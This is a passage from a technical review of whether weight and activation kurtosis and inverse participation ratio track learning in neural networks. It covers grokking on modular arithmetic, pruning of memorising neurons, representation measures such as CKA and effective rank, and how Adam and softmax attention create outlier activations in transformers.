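The two measures also move in opposite directions as the wave forms. If a fraction $s$ of the squared weight is in the wave and the rest is still Gaussian, the raw kurtosis is about $3-1.5s^2$ and the IPR is about $s^2/2$. At $s=0.7$, the raw kurtosis falls to about 2.3 and the IPR rises to about 0.25. A researcher who expects learning to make weights heavier-tailed would conclude from the raw weights that this neuron had learned nothing or had lost something. Kurtosis generally depends on the basis, but here both values are exact and the neuron's function is known.

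The kurtosis of the whole weight matrix is harder to predict, because it also depends on how many neurons take part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the waves in a wide network had nearly the same amplitude in every neuron, which would give the pooled weights a kurtosis of about 1.5. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, reduced most neurons almost to zero while a few grew. If a fraction $f$ of the neurons become equally large waves and the rest shrink to zero, the pooled kurtosis is $1.5/f$. This is 3, the same as before training, if half the neurons become waves, and 15 if a tenth do. Networks that have learned the same rule can therefore have a pooled kurtosis below, at or far above its starting value.

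### Sorting neurons with corrupted labels

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) introduced the use of IPR to separate generalising from memorising neurons. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using the squaring activation described above, and averaged each neuron's IPR over its three lists of weights. When all the labels were correct, the network grokked. Its average IPR rose steadily during training, and the distribution across neurons moved from low to high values.

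They then corrupted some of the labels. In the main experiments, the network trained on half of all pairs (about 4,700), and 35 per cent of these had a random wrong answer as their label. No rule predicts the wrong answers, so accuracy on the roughly 1,650 corrupted pairs measures memorisation directly. Accuracy on unseen pairs, which kept their correct labels, measures generalisation.

Without regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and was also close to 100 per cent correct on the unseen pairs. The IPR distribution had two peaks, and Doshi and colleagues hypothesised that neurons in the high-IPR peak computed the rule while those in the low-IPR peak stored the wrong labels.

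To test this, they removed neurons one at a time, starting from either end of the IPR ranking.

| Accuracy on | Lowest IPR removed first | Highest IPR removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training pairs | falls | stays high |
| Clean training pairs | stays high | falls |
| Unseen pairs | stays high | falls |

When the low-IPR neurons were removed first, training accuracy levelled off at around 65 per cent, which was the share of training labels that were correct. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the previous section, because it comes from an intervention and each order of removal is a control for the other. If removing neurons only did general damage to the network, the order would not determine which ability declined.

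However, accuracy on unseen pairs was close to 100 per cent before any pruning, so removing the memorising neurons could barely improve it. The low-IPR neurons also did more than memorise. Doshi and colleagues found that, in networks with little or no weight decay, these neurons helped to cancel the leftover terms in the wave calculation, so removing them affected the test loss even while accuracy stayed high.

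### What regularisation does to the two groups

Doshi and colleagues repeated the training with several regularisers, which discourage overfitting. With moderate weight decay, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels, and more of its neurons had a high IPR. With stronger weight decay, low-IPR neurons almost disappeared and the network memorised none of the wrong labels. Test accuracy was then 100 per cent, but training accuracy was about 65 per cent because the network gave the true answer even when the training label was wrong. The network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both training and test pairs, and only later lost the memorised answers. Even stronger weight decay made it lose the rule as well.

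Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, also shifted the distribution towards high IPR. The proposed explanation is that the generalising neurons are redundant, whereas memorised answers have no such backup. The 500 neurons have only 48 different non-zero frequencies between them, so several can share one, and losing any one of those neurons does little harm.

BatchNorm is an exception. It standardises each neuron's activations over a batch of examples and then multiplies them by a learned factor. It could also make the network ignore the wrong labels, but the low-IPR neurons remained and the IPR distribution hardly changed. The learned factors were small for low-IPR neurons and large for high-IPR ones, so the memorising neurons contributed little to the output. A network that ignores wrong labels has almost no low-IPR neurons if it was trained with weight decay,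 but can have many if it was trained with BatchNorm. Counting low-IPR neurons therefore doesn't show how much a network's answers depend on memorisation, unless the count also accounts for how strongly each neuron affects the output.

The pattern held only partly in other architectures. In one-layer transformers and three-layer networks with rectifiers, stronger weight decay again raised the IPR of the input weights. But when the three-layer network used BatchNorm, the high-IPR neurons appeared near the output instead of the input, so examining only the first layer would have missed them. Doshi and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with some labels corrupted. Weight decay again made the network ignore the wrong labels, but they had no corresponding statistic because the features that generalise in digit recognition are harder to quantify.

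### Rule and noise within the same neuron

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested the separation under harder conditions. They used addition modulo 113, replaced squaring with rectifiers, and corrupted up to 80 per cent of the labels. Many of their networks did badly on unseen pairs, which left room for pruning to improve generalisation. They ranked the neurons by IPR and kept those above the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs.

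Pruning helped, especially when few labels were wrong, but filtering the neurons' weights by frequency helped much more. For each neuron, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in its answer weights and deleted every other frequency from all three lists, without removing any neurons. Even with 80 per cent of the labels wrong, this brought test accuracy close to 100 per cent. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, largely reproduced the wrong labels. Pruning before filtering worked less well than filtering the full network.

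The comparison suggests that a single neuron often carries part of the rule and part of the memorised noise. A neuron with half of its squared weight in one frequency and the other half spread over the rest has an IPR of about 0.13 under the complex transform, between the random and perfect values. Filtering can separate the two halves, but pruning either keeps or removes both. The clean division between neurons in the original experiment may therefore depend on its easier conditions. Doshi and colleagues stated their hypothesis only for two-layer networks with the squaring activation.

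Liu and Lu also asked whether a measure of concentration was necessary. They devised a score called neuron strength, which uses a neuron's largest weights to estimate the most it could contribute to the output. The score uses neither Fourier coefficients nor fourth powers, yet on addition, pruning by it worked about as well as pruning by IPR. The two scores were also highly correlated. Some of IPR's success may therefore come from the size of generalising neurons' weights rather than their shape. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the neurons that grew under weight decay were those with the most concentrated frequencies.

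### IPR over the course of training

Later work used IPR to follow networks through training without corrupted labels. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. The task was addition modulo 113, and only the scale of the initial weights differed. The mean IPR at the end was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, from which they concluded that both kinds of network had learned the same features. A high IPR is therefore a sign of the wave solution and not of grokking. (The second mean exceeds 1/2, which a complex transform can hardly produce for weights that average zero, so neither figure should be compared directly with values from other papers.)

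In the grokking networks, the mean IPR rose throughout the long plateau in accuracy and kept rising after accuracy reached its maximum. It can therefore show changes that accuracy misses, though that does not mean it gives useful warning.

He, Wang and colleagues explain why the concentration develops. At the start, each neuron contains a random mixture of all frequencies. When the initial weights are small, each frequency grows almost independently of the others, and grows faster as it gets larger. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its phases in the input and answer weights best aligned, comes to dominate the neuron.

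They also followed grokking on addition modulo 23, training on 75 per cent of the pairs with weight decay. In the first stage, the network memorised the training pairs while all the frequencies in a neuron grew at different speeds. In the second stage, the dominant frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100 per cent. The weights of the memorising network were already a perturbed version of the wave solution. Some of the rise in IPR should therefore come before generalisation, and no single value of IPR separates memorisation from generalisation.

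Networks can also generalise equally well with very different degrees of concentration. When Manning-Coe and colleagues used stronger weight decay and small initial weights, they could delete 95 per cent of the weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy, but the mean IPR of these networks was lower by almost a factor of ten. They took this to mean that the wave representation was breaking down. On modular multiplication, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a test accuracy of 0.999 under two learning rules, but a participation score of 0.43 under one and 0.99 under the other, where lower scores mean a more concentrated circuit.

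### Finding the basis without the solution

All of these results depend on the Fourier basis, which researchers chose because they already knew that waves solve modular addition. Doshi and colleagues found that networks learned multiplication modulo 97 under almost the same conditions as addition, but the Fourier basis is wrong for multiplication. Liu and Lu found that pruning by IPR brought no noticeable improvement on multiplication, while pruning by neuron strength brought a significant one.

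The networks do learn waves for multiplication, but the waves appear in the trained weights only when the numbers are reordered. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the reordering, which uses the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Counting from zero, 2 is in position 2 and 6 is in position 3. Their product modulo 7 is 5, which is in position 5, so multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their positions.

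In the ordinary order, a perfect multiplication neuron's Fourier coefficients are spread out even more evenly than those of random weights. For nearly all frequencies, its IPR modulo 97 is $1.5/96$, or about 0.016, compared with about 0.02 for random Gaussian weights, so a ranking by IPR would put this neuron at the memorising end. The kurtosis of its raw weights would still be about 1.5, since reordering doesn't affect kurtosis.

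*Probability-Signature Dynamics* comes closest to finding the basis without looking at a solution. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of frequency competition, by He, Wang and colleagues, starts by writing the weights in the Fourier basis and so assumes that it is the right one. They instead start from the data and tabulate, for each value of the first number, how often each second number occurs with each answer. In modular addition, each of these tables shifts the numbers by a fixed amount. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are the patterns that all the tables preserve, known mathematically as their common eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues show that, in this basis, the main part of the early training dynamics splits into a separate set of equations for each frequency.

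They checked the approximation on addition modulo 7 with 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the right one for 93 per cent of those. They then applied the method to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. The XOR tables for the numbers 0 to 63 share a different set of patterns, the Hadamard basis, which consists of lists of +1s and −1s. As the network trained, neurons dominated by a single Hadamard pattern emerged and grew, as the method predicted. The contrast between bases is even greater here than for a cosine, because a non-constant Hadamard pattern has the lowest possible raw kurtosis, 1, and the highest possible IPR in its own basis, also 1.

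The method does not require inspecting a trained network, but it does require understanding the task. Both bases were derived from complete, error-free tables of the operation, which amount to the rule itself. The tables must also share a full set of eigenvectors. Addition and XOR meet this condition, as does multiplication if zero is excluded, in which case the method would give the discrete-logarithm waves. The analysis also assumes small weights and is not claimed to hold throughout training. Manning-Coe and colleagues had to construct their measures of feature development by hand for each task. Their other measures, based on the direction in which training moves the whole network, apply to any task, but they track the course of training and do not supply a basis in which to read the weights. Natural language has no complete table of questions and answers from which to derive a basis in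 this way.

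## The case that kurtosis marks a reorganisation of representations

Kurtosis might show when a network changed, even though it cannot show which rule the network has learned without a basis suited to the task. On this view, a fall, a rise or a turning point in a layer's activation kurtosis marks when the layer begins to represent its inputs differently. Testing the claim requires separate evidence that a reorganisation took place.

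### Independent signs of reorganisation

The most direct measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can compare the same layer at two checkpoints. The researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints, subtracts each neuron's mean, and tabulates the similarity (the dot product) between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations at the two checkpoints, with one row per input, the simplest version is

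$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Rotating the coordinates or rescaling the whole layer does not affect it. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, used CKA to compare layers within a trained image model. The input embedding and the final output had a coordinate-by-coordinate correlation of only 0.05 but a CKA of 0.58, so inputs that were similar at the start tended to remain similar even though the individual coordinates no longer matched.

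Kurtosis can change while CKA stays at 1. Suppose each of 100 inputs activates only its own neuron. The pooled activations have a kurtosis of 98. A random rotation of the coordinates reduces this to about 3 but preserves every distance between inputs. Conversely, randomly reassigning a layer's activation vectors among the inputs would scramble the similarities between inputs but leave every version of kurtosis unchanged.

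Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use. If $p_i$ is the share of the total in direction $i$, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

which is 1 when a single direction holds everything and equals the width when all directions have equal shares. Papers differ on what the shares refer to. Some use variances and others use singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Two directions with 90 and 10 per cent of the variance give an effective rank of 1.38 by the first convention and 1.75 by the second. Effective rank ignores which input produced which activations, so it is weaker evidence of reorganisation than CKA. On the other hand, it requires no knowledge of the task. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a closely related entropy to follow grokking both on addition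 modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects, without choosing a basis for either.

Researchers can also look for reorganisation without measuring kurtosis. One approach is to test whether a network starts to respond differently to the same intervention. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work on a "critical period" early in training, when temporarily corrupting the data does permanent damage. Later in training, the damage from the same corruption is reversible. Another approach is to look for sudden changes in a quantity tied to the task. For example, *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts reorganisations in image networks by how much the separation between classes changes from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next.

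### A rise in a memory network

Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) gave an early report of kurtosis changing alongside other signs of reorganisation in *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*. They trained 120 copies of a small network, each with 120 hidden neurons, to report whether each stimulus, a list of 100 numbers, matched the one shown five steps earlier. These networks store recent stimuli by changing some of their weights as they run. Training lasted 1,000 epochs on 2,500 stimuli, and every 10 epochs the researchers recorded the hidden layer's response to 2,500 other stimuli.

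Kurtosis fell slightly early in training and later rose steeply, although the text gives no values for either change. Correlations between neurons were mostly close to 1 at first and then moved towards 0. Modularity, the degree to which neurons form groups with stronger correlations within them than between them, increased while the number of groups fell.

The fall in correlation is good evidence that the layer reorganised. If $m$ neurons have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the leading direction holds a share $\rho+(1-\rho)/m$ of the variance. With 120 neurons, this share falls from about 95 per cent at a correlation of 0.95 to about 11 per cent at 0.1. Nearly all the differences between inputs lay along one line before the fall, but afterwards inputs can differ in many ways, so the similarities between them must have changed.

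The evidence that kurtosis marks a particular moment is weaker, because the two signs of reorganisation had no turning point to match the one in kurtosis. The correlations fell throughout training, and modularity rose almost throughout. Groups of neurons were already visible at epoch 10 and were still becoming more distinct after epoch 500.

Gu and colleagues connect the late rise in kurtosis to a build-up of activations near zero. According to their methods section, they recorded these values before the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid turns zero into 0.5, so these neurons are half active rather than silent. Asymmetry may also have contributed, because skewness sets a lower limit on kurtosis and increased in the later stages, steadily in some networks and only temporarily in others.

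It's also unclear whether the reorganisation was an improvement. Accuracy and modularity rose together during training, but when Gu and colleagues compared different networks late in training, the more modular ones were less accurate. They did not test whether kurtosis was related to accuracy.

### A fall in an image model

Lowe and colleagues observed kurtosis moving the other way. Their method, Bootleg, trains a transformer on images without labels. The transformer cuts each image into patches and treats them as tokens. Bootleg uses self-distillation, in which a "student" copy of the model receives some of the patches and learns to predict the activations that a "teacher" copy produces for the missing ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the targets change as the student learns.

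The model had 12 blocks of layers and a width of 384, and trained for 1,200 epochs on ImageNet-1k images. The targets came from blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12. The table gives the excess kurtosis of the targets and the share of variance in their leading direction, averaged over epochs 100 to 199 ("early") and 1,000 to 1,099 ("late"). The "predicted" columns give the results of a calculation explained below.

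| Block | Leading share, early | Excess kurtosis, early | Predicted, early | Leading share, late | Excess kurtosis, late | Predicted, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 123 | 114 | 0.14 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 166 | 160 | 0.20 | 22 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 93 | 86 | 0.10 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 49 | 40 | 0.09 | 4 | 3 |

The late targets all have excess kurtosis above 3, the value for a Laplace distribution. Lowe and colleagues call them near-Gaussian, which is true only by comparison with the early targets.

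Over the same run, effective rank and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier both rose. The classifier labels each image according to the images with the most similar activations, so the rise in its accuracy is direct evidence of reorganisation.

The fall in the leading direction's share is less independent of kurtosis than it looks. Bootleg rescales each token's 384 target activations to have mean 0 and variance 1. If one neuron holds a share $q$ of a token's total squared activation and the others are Gaussian, the token's kurtosis is about

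$$384\,q^2+3(1-q)^2$$

The "predicted" columns show this value minus 3, with the leading direction's share as $q$. The early predictions are within 10 of the reported value in every block. They would be about half as large if two neurons shared the leading direction equally. Lowe and colleagues do not identify the leading direction, but their averages suggest it was close to a single neuron. The falls in kurtosis and in the leading share would then be largely the same event, in which one neuron stopped dominating.

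Kurtosis was useful for interpreting the training loss. Early on, a student could score well by predicting only the leading direction. As the targets became more varied, they were harder to predict in the earlier blocks, and the loss for block 8 rose from 0.30 to 0.54. The total loss rose from about 0.32 at epoch 700 to 0.38 at the end, even though accuracy and effective rank were still improving.

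A second run, which used only block 12 as the target, gives strong evidence against using kurtosis to identify improvement. Its loss fell throughout, but its accuracy and effective rank fell sharply from about epoch 1,000 because the teacher and student were losing information together. The kurtosis of block 12 still followed almost the same course as in the successful run. Lowe and colleagues conclude that activation kurtosis can serve as a check within a run but cannot distinguish a healthy run from a collapsing one. There was only one run of each kind, but one counterexample is enough to show that kurtosis can fall without a lasting improvement in the representation.

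In both studies, the activations spread over more directions, yet kurtosis ended higher in the memory networks and lower in the image model. This may be because the leading direction lined up differently with individual neurons at the start. In the memory networks, most neurons rose and fell together, so none stood out and spreading the activity removed no outliers. In the image model, the leading direction seems to have been a single extreme neuron, so spreading the activity removed the main source of kurtosis. Training can also make one direction more dominant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of the language model Pythia-160M, a single direction accounts for up to 93 per cent of the variance, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in untrained copies.

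### Three phases found without kurtosis

Language models go through more clearly separated stages. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia and OLMo-2 models through training. For each checkpoint, they took the last layer's activations at the final token of about 15,000 passages. They measured effective rank and how steeply variance declines from the largest direction to the smallest, but not kurtosis.

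Effective rank fell rapidly during the "warmup" phase, when the optimiser's step size was still increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase and shrank again in a "compression-seeking" phase. OLMo-2-7B may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression later in training.

A measure of memorisation peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase. It compares a model's predictions with those of a lookup program that finds the longest phrase in the training data matching the current text and counts what came next. About 89 per cent of the matching phrases were five tokens or shorter, so "memorisation" here mostly means knowing the statistics of short phrases, which also helps on new text, rather than storing individual examples. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly in the compression-seeking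 phase.

On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in the six models tested. Lowe and colleagues' image model showed the opposite relation. Neither a rise nor a fall in effective rank therefore always means improvement, even though the measure does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

The three phases do not imply any particular kurtosis curve. If a layer's activations are jointly Gaussian, every neuron has a kurtosis of 3, whether the effective rank is 2 or 2,000. OLMo-2-7B provides a partial comparison. The vocabulary kurtosis that Avrahamy and colleagues tracked in its MLP weights levelled off early in training, while the effective rank of its last-layer activations kept rising and falling. The two measures need not agree, since they describe different parts of the model, but a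 flat kurtosis curve is compatible with continuing reorganisation elsewhere in the model.

The directions with the most variance may also matter little to what the model can do. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten from Pythia-1B's representation, its SciQ accuracy barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225, slightly below chance for four-option questions. If a layer's extreme activations come from these directions, kurtosis may mainly track a part of the representation that the model hardly uses for the task.

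Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. They also reproduced the phases in a small linear model that had fewer representation dimensions than classes and was trained on data where some classes were more common than others. The compression phase disappeared when the classes were equally common or the model had enough dimensions. The phases may therefore depend more on uneven token frequencies and limited width than on anything specific to understanding language.

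### Shuffled targets

A curve can have stages even when there is nothing to learn about the task. Researchers can check for this by training a matched network on shuffled targets, which keeps the training procedure but breaks the connection between inputs and correct answers. Rajpal and Goodman ran this control on two measures of compression (*Invariance before structure*, 2026).

Their system feeds a chaotic signal into a network of 500 neurons with fixed random connections. An added layer of ten units, the bottleneck, learns to summarise the network's state so that a simple readout can predict the next input. Training directly changes only the bottleneck, so the curves describe this layer and do not show learning in the network beneath it.

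The first measure, state-space compression, is high when the bottleneck's activity predicts its own future better than the 500 neurons do individually. The second, parameter-space compression, is high when the bottleneck's activity contains little information about the random network's settings, such as the strength of its connections. Rajpal and Goodman varied these settings across 100 versions of the system and trained each for 100 epochs. Parameter-space compression rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the increase occurring by about epoch 8. State-space compression fell until about epoch 10 and then rose, with half of the increase occurring by about epoch 40.

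To test whether these curves showed the system first simplifying its representation and then learning the task, Rajpal and Goodman trained further systems on targets that were either in the wrong order or from a different signal. State-space compression still fell early but did not recover. Parameter-space compression still rose, but only to about 0.85, completing roughly two fifths of the full increase. Only the later changes in both measures therefore required a learnable task. The difference between real and shuffled targets had the same sign in all ten matched pairs, for both measures and both kinds of shuffling.

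Rajpal and Goodman did not measure kurtosis, but the same control would work for it. In an image classifier, one could train two networks with the same initial weights, optimiser and images, giving one the correct labels and the other labels shuffled among the images. Any change in kurtosis that appeared in both networks could not depend on the true relation between images and labels. For Gu and colleagues' memory networks, the control would show whether the early fall in kurtosis, the later rise, or both depend on recognising familiar stimuli.

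The result would be ambiguous if the shuffled labels stayed fixed, because the network could memorise them, as Doshi and colleagues' networks memorised wrong answers. A third network could therefore train on labels that are reshuffled every epoch, which leaves no lasting image-label pairs to memorise. If kurtosis changed with correct labels and with fixed shuffled labels, but not with reshuffled ones, that would suggest the change comes from fitting individual examples. A change that occurred only with correct labels would depend on the real structure of the task, but CKA between checkpoints would still be needed to show that it coincided with a reorganisation. If kurtosis changed in the same way in all three networks, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the optimiser, the architecture or the images.

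## The case that the optimiser and architecture set activation kurtosis

In transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream often grow far larger than the others. Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, one such coordinate can account for almost all of the measured kurtosis. Several research groups argue that the size of these coordinates depends mainly on the optimiser and the architecture. If they are right, a rising kurtosis curve reflects those choices more than what the network learned.

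The extreme values come in two forms. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is unusually large at most tokens. A massive activation is even larger but appears in a few coordinates at only a few tokens, typically the first token or a punctuation mark, and its value is nearly the same for every text. Both raise per-token kurtosis, so averaging kurtosis over all tokens mixes their effects.

Most research on these outliers is about quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to reduce the memory and computation needed to run it. Four bits allow only 16 different values, and if those have to cover a range from −100 to 100, ordinary activations between −1 and 1 become almost indistinguishable. Removing outliers is useful only if the model still performs as well as before, so these studies usually report performance alongside kurtosis. This comparison also tests whether kurtosis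 is a sign of learning. If two networks reach the same loss, one with a kurtosis of 3 and the other with 300, extreme values are not necessary for reaching that loss.

### A test for special coordinates

Each layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through weight matrices. Rotating the residual stream and applying the opposite rotation to those matrices would leave the network's function unchanged, so this structure doesn't single out individual coordinates. Yet Tim Dettmers had found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated the cause, using kurtosis to detect a privileged basis.

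"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" argues that without a privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction, so a single token's activations should look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3. A higher value implies a privileged basis. A value of 3 does not rule one out, because the activations of the features themselves could be Gaussian.

Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. Its per-token kurtosis, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then tested two possible causes.

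The first candidate cause was layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations before a layer reads them. The standard version subtracts the mean across coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one scale for all coordinates. The model with this version performed identically, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

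The second was numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add very large numbers to very small ones, so a network might benefit from keeping its large features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model's matrices barely changed its loss of about 3.02, which suggests that the finished network did not depend on this separation. To check whether precision mattered during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, one with the same rotation everywhere and one with a different rotation for every read and write.

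Both models matched the original's loss within about a billion tokens, and both had a residual stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when the activations of the model with a single rotation were rotated back into the coordinates that the layers use, they were about as heavy-tailed as the original's. The model with many rotations was only slightly heavy-tailed even in those coordinates. That model is the stronger evidence against reading kurtosis as a sign of learning, since it learned the task equally well without concentrating its activity in a few coordinates. It also suggests that outliers grow large only when many layers share the same axes and reinforce one another.

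With these causes excluded, Adam, the optimiser used to train the models, was the strongest remaining candidate for the cause of the dependence on the axes. Elhage and colleagues said they had not proved that Adam was responsible.

### How Adam favours the coordinate axes

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

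$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Apart from a correction in the first steps, it then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall step size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ removes most of the effect of the gradient's size. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as far as one whose gradient is always 10, provided that $\epsilon$ is much smaller than either.

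This makes Adam's steps depend on the axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, in a direction about 6 degrees from the first axis. Adam's first step moves both equally, at 45 degrees to that axis. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along the gradient. SGD would take the same path with or without the rotation, so rotating a network's weights, training with SGD and rotating back gives the same model as training without the rotation. This also holds for SGD with momentum, which replaces the gradient with its running average.

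Adam also moves weights further when their gradients are consistent over time. With the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$, a weight with a constant gradient moves by a full step at each update, while one whose gradient randomly changes sign typically moves by about 0.23 of a full step, and these moves largely cancel. A coordinate that many layers push steadily in one direction could therefore grow quickly even if each push has little effect on the loss.

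None of this explains why only a few coordinates become extreme. He et al. give a partial account by splitting the change in kurtosis at each update into a part proportional to the step size and parts proportional to its higher powers. They found that the latter account for most of the increase. This fits their observation that smaller steps produce fewer outliers. Halving the step size divides a squared term by four, so twice as many steps produce half the total effect.

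### Optimisers compared at similar performance

The simplest test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. In a language model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The comparison is clean because the losses were equal, but the model was very small.

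*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more optimisers on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. All the models in the table used a single scale in their normalisation layers and a modified form of attention described below.

| Optimiser | Average kurtosis | Perplexity |
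|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Like Adam, RMSProp divides by the square root of the running average of squared gradients, but it does not average the gradient itself. SGD with momentum had the lowest perplexity, possibly because the SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. The comparison shows that a transformer with a kurtosis of only 5 can reach a lower perplexity than one trained with Adam, but the difference in training length means it does not show that SGD is better. The result for SGD without momentum is less useful because that model was much worse.

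Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam is the closest match to Adam. It applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It still scales the step separately along each direction, but the directions are random instead of the network's own axes. With both models trained for the same number of steps, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3 and perplexity rose by only 0.2.

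He and colleagues tested a similar idea with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients and updates those coordinates during training. They used OPT models with 125 million parameters in two designs, one with standard normalisation layers and their own "Outlier Protected" design, which has none. They measured their neuron-scale version of kurtosis, which is 1 when all neurons are equally active.

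| Training set-up | Standard: kurtosis | Standard: perplexity | Outlier Protected: kurtosis | Outlier Protected: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 3.6 | 15.64 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 | 15.53 | 7.1 | 15.15 |
| Larger step size as well | 61.4 | 15.40 | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ as well | 43.6 | 15.19 | 6.0 | 14.89 |
| SOAP, with the original $\epsilon$ | 5.1 | 14.80 | 1.2 | 14.71 |

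Perplexity improves at every step down the table in both designs, while kurtosis first rises and then falls. A reader might therefore conclude that better models have higher kurtosis from the first three rows alone, or lower kurtosis from the last three.

A larger $\epsilon$ makes Adam less adaptive, and it lowered kurtosis in small models without harming them. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it also brought the peak kurtosis below 10, but training became much slower. The larger model's result can't show that the outliers were unnecessary, because the models with larger and smaller $\epsilon$ did not reach the same loss at the same point in training.

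### Attention and the first token

Kaul and colleagues found that part of the kurtosis comes from the way transformers distribute attention, in addition to the part caused by the optimiser. For each token, an attention head collects information from earlier tokens. It gives each of them a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights must sum to 1 even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant. Kaul and colleagues argue that the first token receives so much of this unused attention because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. When they let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the fifth token became dominant instead.

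They replaced softmax with "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If all the scores $x_j$ are very negative, all the weights can now be close to zero. The table shows the effect of this change and of OrthoAdam, separately and together, on models with 130 million parameters. These models trained for eight times as many steps as the Adam and OrthoAdam models in the optimiser comparison.

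| Model and change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no change | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2, softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2, both | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2, no change | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2, softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2, OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
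| Llama 2, both | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

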